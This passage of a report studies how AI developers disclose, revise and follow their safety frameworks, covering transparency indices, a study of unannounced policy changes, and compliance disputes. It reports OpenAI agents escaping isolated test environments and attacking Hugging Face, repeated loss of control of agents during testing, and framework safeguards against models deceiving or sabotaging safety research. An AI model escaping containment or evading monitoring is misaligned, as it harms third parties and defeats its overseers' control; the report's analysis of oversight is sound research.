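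Companies could also respond to their draft scores, whether or not they had sent a report. These exchanges raised the final scores by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that assigns several employees to its response will probably gain more points than an equally open company that doesn't reply.

A company can get a decent score without sending a report. Anthropic got 46 points without one, more than Google (41), Amazon (39) and OpenAI (35), which all sent reports. But a fair comparison between companies that sent reports and those that didn't would need a score based only on what was public before the researchers contacted them. Publishing that score next to the final one would show readers how open a company had been and how much it added when asked.

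### Letters from campaigners and journalists

A letter takes much less work than a survey, and anyone can send one. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a 2024 accord on AI and elections. It listed the documents it had already found, asked for a statement on progress, and suggested that companies address the numbered commitments one by one. It later published the correspondence, so readers can see the question, the answer and often the job title of the person who replied.

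Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon twelve days after the deadline and did not follow the suggested order. The reply discusses responsible AI in general terms, with some detail on red-teaming and the invisible watermarks in Amazon's image and video models. It mentions encrypting customers' data but not protecting Amazon's own model weights, which was one of the commitments.

Google did address each commitment separately, which makes its reply far easier to code but not always more informative. Under the commitment on model weights and insider threats, it wrote that its models are within Google's infrastructure, where it can apply its own security framework. It then described a cyber defence initiative and an industry coalition. The answer doesn't mention an insider threat programme or how many people can copy the weights. A coder who checked only whether Google had written something under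 each heading would give it full marks.

Other replies were shorter. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day by pointing to a recent post on its preparations for elections. Arm, a chip designer, first asked when the deadline was, because the letter said "Monday, January 16th" and the 16th was a Thursday.

Most of the replies came from communications or policy staff, which is unsurprising because the Brennan Center had sent some of its letters to press offices. These staff know what the company is prepared to say in public, but they are unlikely to know firsthand whether a security control works. Writing to the head of security might produce a better answer, but it might well get no reply. Journalists who ask for comment face the same difficulty, usually with less time, but they can ask about a particular incident and report that a company declined to answer.

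### Whether being asked and scored changes disclosure

The 2024 transparency reports are good evidence that asking can make companies publish more, at least for a while. Companies wrote these reports because the researchers requested them, so it is hard to think of another cause for most of the new information in them. Some of it might have come out later anyway, but probably not on so many subjects at once.

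Asking companies for information has also produced disclosures on security, even though companies have an excuse not to discuss it. In the third edition, eight of 13 companies described measures to prevent the theft or unauthorised release of their model weights. They included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes some of these disclosures to the index itself. The White House study had found no adequate disclosure on this from 11 of 16 companies, but the two studies cover different companies and apply different standards, so the figures don't measure a trend.

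The effect may not last. The share of contacted companies that sent a report fell from 14 of 19 in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 edition all finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low place but have little incentive to reach a high one. If they are right, an index will mostly influence companies near the bottom that care about the embarrassment.

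Research on other industries gives this idea some support. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, found that among several hundred companies given environmental ratings, those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did, especially if they were in highly regulated industries or had cheap improvements available. Disclosure is often cheap, because a company may only have to publish a number it already has. The scores of AI21 Labs and OpenAI fit this pattern, since AI21 Labs started at 25 points and OpenAI at 48. But two companies are weak evidence, and a company with a low score has more room to rise.

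Bommasani and colleagues cite a study with a stronger design, Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to an earlier test of face recognition systems. The first test had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three had narrowed these gaps considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had started with. Amazon and Kairos serve as a comparison group, which makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving anyway. Raji and Buolamwini also measured the systems directly instead of relying on what the companies said about them.

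AI safety indices have no such comparison group because they cover nearly all the leading developers. Researchers could create one by introducing a new question to half of the companies in one edition and to the rest in the next. If the first half published more on that subject before the next edition, the question would probably be the reason. The result would be uncertain with only nine or so companies, but it would be more informative than tracking an average over time.

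Interviews can reveal the internal arguments behind a company's response. Bommasani and colleagues also describe research by Kogen, who examined internal documents from Ranking Digital Rights and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly had an influence. However, employees may overstate a ranking's influence when speaking to people who support it, or understate it to protect the company.

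A company can also respond to a poor score by dropping out, which may be why xAI stopped answering the AI Safety Index survey. Mandatory reporting largely removes that option. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the law required them to report emissions every year.

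## How published policies change

Even an accurate score goes out of date when the company revises the policy. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to pause training under certain conditions. Anthropic has since replaced that promise, so the old score may reflect a commitment the company no longer makes. Researchers can prevent this by listing the policy version next to each score and scoring again after every revision.

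A revision can also be evidence, because it shows which promises a company retained, loosened or dropped after some experience with them.

### Kinds of change

Zhu sorts material changes, which alter what a commitment requires, by their effect. A company weakens a commitment if the new version requires less, as when Microsoft changed how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. It removes a commitment if nothing in the new version corresponds to that commitment. It relocates a commitment if the commitment now appears only in another document, or in a section of recommendations that don't bind the company.

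Coders who read only a company's main safety policy can mistake a commitment that has moved to another document for one that has been deleted. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to audit the company's security program, and version 3.0 has no such passage. But Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework still describes regular testing and independent review of security controls, so Zhu records the commitment as relocated.

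A silent revision is a material policy change that the company doesn't identify in its own published account of the revision. The term applies whatever the company's reason for leaving the change out.

### How researchers find changes

Researchers first need both versions of a policy, which often means searching the Internet Archive for the older one. Software can then compare the files line by line and mark every insertion and deletion. This works well for small edits, but after a complete rewrite nearly every line differs, and a coder has to take each old commitment and look for the passage that now covers the same subject.

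Companies can help by publishing a changelog, which lists the changes, or a redline, a marked-up copy that shows them all. The quality of these records varies even within one company. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to record any changes from the previous version in a changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which was the largest.

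Companies sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and had replaced it by 28 March with a different text under the same number. The original scope covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so a model that only equalled them was no longer covered. Meta also reworded the condition under which it would withhold a model. Of the nine such replacements that Zhu found, this was the only one with material changes. The others mostly fixed typing errors, links and broken characters.

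Trackers such as the Midas Project's Watchtower can catch edits like Meta's, though the Watchtower doesn't measure how common unannounced changes are. Automated tracking is faster but can cover only the pages on its list. Open Terms Archive, for instance, follows English-language terms for the European Union from a server in Germany, so it could miss a change made only for American users.

Some companies keep their own archives. On its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page, Anthropic preserves the original wording of safety goals that it has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good as outside bug hunters at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards. The page gives the February 2026 wording, the target date and the completion date, so readers can check the result against the original promise.

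### Measuring silent revision

*Silent Revision*, which Zhu completed in September 2026, is the first study to measure how much of this change companies disclose. It covers every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that Zhu could retrieve. Only seven developers had published more than one numbered or dated version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across the twelve pairs studied in full. This total counts a commitment once for each pair it appears in, so the number of distinct commitments is lower.

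Zhu coded each material change as announced, partially announced or silent. There are two rates, because a partial announcement can count as silence or not:

strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent / all material changes

Microsoft doubled its update interval from six months to twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". Because this wording discloses that the interval changed but not that it doubled, the change counts as silent under the strict rate but not under the lenient one.

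The eight pairs for which companies had published an account contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes that were not announced at all, is 118/392, or 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Existing commitments changed: share weakened, removed or relocated |
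|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
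| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Long explanations didn't make revisions much easier to follow. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and the lowest rate, 48%. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less (a rank correlation of −0.58), but eight pairs are too few to be confident in this pattern.

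Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That share falls to about 48% of all material changes if the count includes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. The 75% figure is the right one for what happens to existing commitments, but it doesn't show that frameworks as a whole became weaker, since some of the new commitments may matter more than those they replaced.

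Companies also disclosed weakenings less fully than strengthenings. Under the strict rate, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is the clearest case: all six weakenings were silent, but only two of the ten strengthenings were.

### How firm the numbers are

The rates depend on how finely a coder divides the text. Suppose a company loosens three testing commitments in the same section and its changelog clearly describes only one. Counted separately, two of the three changes are silent, so the strict rate is 67%. If the section counts as a single unit, and one announced change makes the whole unit announced, the rate is zero. When Zhu regrouped the changes by section this way, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. If a section counts as silent when most of its changes are,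 the strict rate is 58%. The share of silent changes is substantial under each method, but the two-thirds figure applies only to individual commitments.

Leaving out xAI also lowers the rates. Zhu found no account of any of the company's four revisions, so there was nothing to compare the changes with. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. It seems odd to leave a company out because it explained nothing, so a good summary would report the rates with and without xAI.

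The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain than the overall rates. It almost disappears under the lenient rate, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. The gap therefore depends on which changes count as partially announced, the distinction on which Zhu's coders agreed least. The statistical test (p = 0.022) also treats the changes as independent, although many come from the same revision and changelog. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which gives the result some support, but OpenAI's pair has only two strengthenings and the larger of Anthropic's pairs has only four.

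Zhu also had no comparison group. Nobody has measured how much banks or drug companies leave out when they revise their public policies, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said what the company would do if a model became too capable for its security measures. The policy's "ASL-3" security standard was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that required this standard, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised to delete a finished model's weights if it couldn't reduce the risk of storing them in any other way.

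Version 3.0 makes the promise to delay depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the newest version in early December, also says that if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can.

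Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation many readers would worry about most. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

The change is real but easy to overstate. The old policy, version 2.2, required particular safeguards, whereas Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it required Anthropic to stop training unless it "could be certain that AI would be safe". In a footnote, Anthropic also warned that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. A coder who read only the main text would record the loss of an unconditional promise, when the promise already had an exception. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider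 makes the same point but concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of a firmer commitment.

The pause rule for ASL-3 security had also lost much of its practical effect, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025. In 2026, readers mainly lost the assurance that the same rule would apply to the next levels, for which Anthropic had never finished defining the safeguards.

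Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

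Anthropic adds in the policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers then set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic discussed the change to its pause promise at length, so Zhu codes that change as announced. But 58 of the revision's 86 material changes count as silent under the strict rate, and 27 under the lenient one. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which at the time had one entry, cyber operations. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision.

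Zhu's coding is sometimes generous about what counts as announced. It counts the removal of Anthropic's promise to delete weights as announced because Anthropic explained that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader could tell that firm promises had been weakened, but probably not that this one had been removed. A stricter definition of "announced" would raise the rate of silent changes.

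### Google DeepMind's research threshold

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 dropped the "2x" and the baseline years from its threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI progress. Another change to the same sentence may matter more. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way, and version 3.0 covers one that "has been used" to do so. Under the old wording, a model could meet the threshold if it was found able to cause the acceleration. Under the new wording, the acceleration apparently has to happen first, so any warning would come late. Zhu's note on the revised threshold mentions only the missing number. Coders who record each changed part of a commitment separately are less likely to overlook a change like this.

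Google DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", which would lead most readers to expect a more precise threshold. Zhu found no explanation of why the company removed the number, and codes the change as partially announced because the company mentioned the thresholds but did not say what had happened to this one.

There is a reasonable technical case for dropping a number that nobody can measure. Anthropic has had trouble with a similar threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers asked whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 and revised the threshold again in version 3.4. It now also specifies what to compare the rate with and how to treat other causes of faster progress. These revisions show that such numbers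 are hard to define, but also that a company can define them better rather than dropping them. However, some of the revisions may have made the threshold harder to reach, so a more detailed definition doesn't necessarily make the commitment stricter.

### Other pause promises

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

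Meta reports in its changelog that the rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because the old text already required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new text, Meta can deploy a model that started out as high-risk only if it has strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu codes the change as moving in both directions and therefore counts it as a weakening.

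OpenAI announced its clause about adjusting safeguards in response to rivals, but not a footnote under which smaller or modified versions of a model below the "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. The footnote doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it could apply to many more models than the clause.

### What the law requires

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The Act doesn't define "material modification". Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

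Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong thing for these rules to require, because a company can explain persuasively why it changed its framework without identifying every promise it loosened. A company can meet even the EU's requirement to explain "how" with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive". Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text.

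One objection is that companies and critics will disagree about which changes are material, and a company could leave out an awkward change by calling it a clarification. For example, Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of the two main updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but wrote in the policy's changelog that one involved "some substantive changes". Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy.

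A redline avoids this dispute because it shows every edit, and it takes the company almost no effort to produce. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marks all five changes, but two of them count as silent under the strict rate when judged by the company's two written summaries. However, a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and Anthropic didn't state the direction of those two changes in any text. Zhu suggests that a redline alone would satisfy the proposed duty, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state a direction. Requiring both a redline and a short list would be better, because the list would show what the company considers important and readers could check the redline for anything missing from it.

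So far there is no sign that the justification duty has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but these groups are too small and too different to show the law's effect. xAI's revision of June 2026 is a clearer warning sign. It made 44 material changes, 24 of them weakenings, and Zhu found no published account of it.

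Legal minimums can also lead companies to weaken stronger voluntary promises. Microsoft said it moved from a six-month interval to a twelve-month one to align with "regulatory obligations", and twelve months is the longest interval the EU Code allows.

### Adaptation or retreat

Companies wrote the first frameworks before they had much experience with dangerous capabilities, and some early rules were probably mistaken. A company that weakens a commitment may therefore be making it more realistic. It may also have made the commitment when it was easy to keep and loosened it when competition made it hard to keep.

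The finding that 75% of changes loosened old commitments is consistent with either adaptation or weakening. Companies that were only learning might be expected to tighten about as many rules as they loosened, but they would mostly loosen rules if their first frameworks were too ambitious. When a company publishes no changelog or reasons, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

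Both readings of Anthropic's version 3.0 are partly right, judging by the company's own statements. Anthropic learned that the biology tests were ambiguous. But it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reports, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Making a promise depend on what rivals do may be wise, but it is still a retreat from the earlier promise, which was mostly independent of them. Google DeepMind stated no reason for the change to its threshold.

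Dates would provide better evidence of whether a company was adapting or retreating. Internal test results showing that a threshold was unworkable several months before the company changed it would support adaptation, whereas a change made shortly before the release of a model that the old rule would have blocked would support retreat. Researchers could also check whether the company replaced the old rule with something equally easy to verify, and whether it still follows the old practice internally. A company may continue a practice it no longer promises, so this last check would require access to records or staff.

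When a company changes a policy, actions that set back its own work are also evidence of its motives. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reports that it also paused some of its most advanced training. A company that only wanted looser rules would have had little reason to pause. Still, the pause followed a public security incident, and only a comparison of the old and new texts would show whether the rules became stricter.

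Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework may offer another test of whether companies are retreating from their safety commitments. The case that they are will be weaker if the framework includes a duty to slow down regardless of what competitors do, and stronger if every such duty still depends on competitors.

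## Whether companies do what their policies say

A company can leave its safety policy unchanged for years and still not follow it. To check whether a company follows its policy, researchers need evidence of what it does, and how much they can get depends on what the company promised to do.

### Who can check a commitment

Some commitments are promises to publish something, such as a safety framework or a model card. Anyone can check these by looking for the document and its date. Others concern acts that outsiders can observe with some effort, for instance by reading the rules of a bug bounty or testing whether an image model marks its output. The rest concern internal acts, such as limiting who can copy model weights, monitoring AI agents during tests, or pausing training. Outsiders can normally check these only if the company gives them access, an employee talks, a regulator obtains records,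 or something goes wrong in public.

One sentence in a policy can contain both promises that outsiders can check and promises they can't. For example, a company might commit to testing every model for hacking ability before release and publishing the results. Anyone can see whether it published results, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model. But they can't tell whether the company ran the tests before release, or whether it left out the worst results.

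Research on compliance has mostly measured what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also covered internal acts, but counted them only if the company had published evidence of them. The finding that 12 of 20 Seoul signatories have a safety framework is also about what companies have published. The same companies promised not to deploy models with intolerable risks, but researchers have no comparable way to count how many have kept that promise.

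According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks have so far been "limited" because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist.

Most of the breaches researchers discover will involve publication, because a late document is easier to notice than a skipped internal test. Finding few breaches of internal promises is therefore weak evidence that companies keep those promises. Known breaches will also come disproportionately from companies that made precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break.

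*Position* (2026), a paper on what outside tests can verify, compares the access needed to verify each rule with the access an independent verifier can get, and calls the shortfall the "audit gap". It marks a rule green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if the tools now in wide use could not. A promise to publish a framework would be green, while a promise to monitor every internal agent would be amber or red, depending on how much access a researcher thinks an outsider could reasonably get. The paper acknowledges that this is a matter of judgement.

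### Documented cases

#### Grok 4

In the Seoul commitments, xAI agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. But Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had a safety framework. xAI released the model in July 2025 and published a card the following month.

The evidence of the delay is strong because anyone could check that the model card was missing. It is less clear that xAI broke a promise. The Seoul text doesn't mention model cards or set a deadline for reporting, and xAI never signed the White House commitments, which call for a report on each significant new model. The delay also doesn't show whether xAI tested Grok 4 before releasing it, because a company that tested carefully and published late would look the same from outside as one that started testing after critics complained.

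#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken its own framework under SB 53 came in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI put its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in the high-risk category, and the Midas Project alleged that the company released it without those safeguards.

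OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

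OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but readers have reason to doubt it because the company explained the unclear rule on the day the explanation helped it. The explanation also appeared outside the framework, so researchers who compared only the framework's successive versions would have missed it.

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to judge whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive test for this, and relied on indirect tests and its internal experts' opinion. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to question OpenAI's judgement but doesn't refute it, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the framework's standard.

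OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards, so the dispute is mainly about what the framework required. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

#### Bug bounties and the testing of GPT-4o

A company can also keep a promise in a way that defeats its purpose, as some did with the bug bounties they promised the White House. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met this commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. The evidence is good because companies publish the rules of these programmes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, thought even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies",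 because the promise was so vague.

The companies also promised to red-team their models before release. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. The whistleblower also said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI did test the model, so on a strict reading it kept the promise. The account comes from one unnamed person, which limits how far it can be trusted, but an outsider could hardly have learned about the schedule any other way. A coder who had only OpenAI's published description of its testing would have recorded the promise as kept.

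#### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of an internal safeguard occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

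The state says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

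Nobody disputes that the agents escaped, but no court has yet tested the allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The escape alone doesn't prove it, because a company can follow its monitoring policy and still miss an attack. If OpenAI did need another company to tell it about an attack lasting more than two days, though, its monitoring was not robust, whether or not staff followed the policy.

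California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI disclosed at most 34% of them. A researcher comparing companies by their published incidents could then rank OpenAI below a company that had just as many incidents and disclosed none.

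Even accurate statements about an incident can be incomplete. Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July attack had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a coder who read only OpenAI's account could wrongly record that nobody's data was involved.

These cases can't show how often companies break their promises. They became known through public releases, leaks and a lawsuit, and three of the four involve OpenAI, which journalists and regulators watch closely. A company that appears in none of them may have behaved better or attracted less attention.

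### Decoupling and the chemical industry

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, while their everyday work continues much as before. Sociologists call a lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling. A single broken promise is not enough to show it. It can also happen without dishonesty, since one team might write a safety rule in good faith while the engineers it applies to never change their routine.

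Researchers can't yet measure decoupling (the gap between policy and practice) across AI companies, but they have studied it in the chemical industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's American trade association created it in 1989, after several disasters had reduced public trust, especially the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

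The codes required companies to reduce waste and pollution but let each one decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check the results. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. In 1990, 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care, and by 1996 the number had grown to 160. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with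 what they would expect for its size and sector:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

King and Lenox found no evidence that this figure improved faster for members than for other firms, as it should have if the programme worked. They also found that firms with higher emissions than others in their sector were more likely to take part, so membership was a poor sign of a clean company.

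Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubt that either of the earlier study's two results settles the matter. In one model, members improved more slowly than non-members, but firms that find pollution hard to reduce may be keener to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is. In the other model, which controlled for stable differences between firms, there was no statistically significant difference. That model depends on the few plants that switched membership status, so it may have been too imprecise to detect a real effect.

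To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to help predict whether it would join. For example, pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might persuade a firm to join, but shouldn't directly change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes. Their data covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, they found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the general decline. The lack of a benefit is the firmer finding, since the increase did not appear in every version.

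A defender of Responsible Care replied, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. The objection is fair, because both studies cover years before outside certification began. Their findings are evidence about self-regulation without verification, which is how most AI safety commitments have worked so far.

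#### How far the evidence carries over

Like AI safety frameworks, the chemical codes let companies set their own targets and report their own progress, and outsiders could not easily check the work. Lenox adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that a failure of self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which tempts individual firms to rely on the efforts of others. An accident at one AI developer could similarly damage trust in all of them.

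But AI companies have more reason to follow their policies than the chemical firms in Responsible Care had. There are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical firms, and most are well known, so a careless one may find it harder to hide behind its industry's reputation. Each developer also writes its own framework, while Responsible Care had one set of codes for all its members. California can now fine large developers for breaking their frameworks.

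For researchers, the biggest difference between the chemical and AI industries is the lack of data on AI companies. King and Lenox measured routine emissions, which the law required chemical firms to report, because major accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm. AI catastrophes are also too rare to compare companies by. Escapes from test environments may now be common enough for researchers to use if the law required every developer to report them under one definition. Until then, the chemical studies give good reason to doubt that an unverified policy changes conduct by itself, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI companies ignore their policies.

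### Is a stated policy a poor guide to practice?

The argument that it is has four premises.

1. A company benefits from publishing a safety policy whether or not it follows it.
2. Following the policy is costly.
3. Outsiders can't see whether the company follows it.
4. If they do find out, the company loses less than it saved.

If all four are true, some companies will promise more than they do, and readers won't know which ones.

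The first premise is plausible, because a policy can reassure customers and governments before anyone has tested it. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, which fits a concern for reputation. This finding doesn't show that those firms joined cynically, since a firm with a valuable reputation also has a reason to protect it by improving its practices.

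Whether the second premise holds depends on the commitment. Careful testing can delay a release, and pausing training could make a developer lose its lead. Protecting model weights is expensive, but a company has its own commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing them.

A company's policy is a better guide to whether it will publish a report than to what its staff do during a test, because outsiders can check whether a report was published but can't observe most of what happens inside the company.

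The fourth is less true than it was in 2023, when most promises had no legal force, but fines alone may not deter companies from breaking them. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a company $20 million, and a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the breach and imposing SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000. Even if the fine were certain, it would be only a twentieth of the savings, so most of the deterrence has to come from court orders, lost customers and damaged reputations.

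A company's stated policy is an unreliable guide to what it does internally, but it may still be informative. Companies with detailed policies could be more careful on average, though nobody has measured this well enough to say by how much.

#### Good practice without good documents

Policies can also make a company look worse than it is, and Stelling and colleagues concede that this applies to their own scores. For example, the White House commitments mentioned testing whether a model can copy itself. Meta told Transformer that it didn't test for that specifically but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability. A coder looking only for self-replication tests would have missed the hacking tests.

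Researchers therefore can't correct for the gap by marking every company down a little. That would be too lenient on companies that exaggerate and unfair to those that do more than they publish.

#### What public promises are still good for

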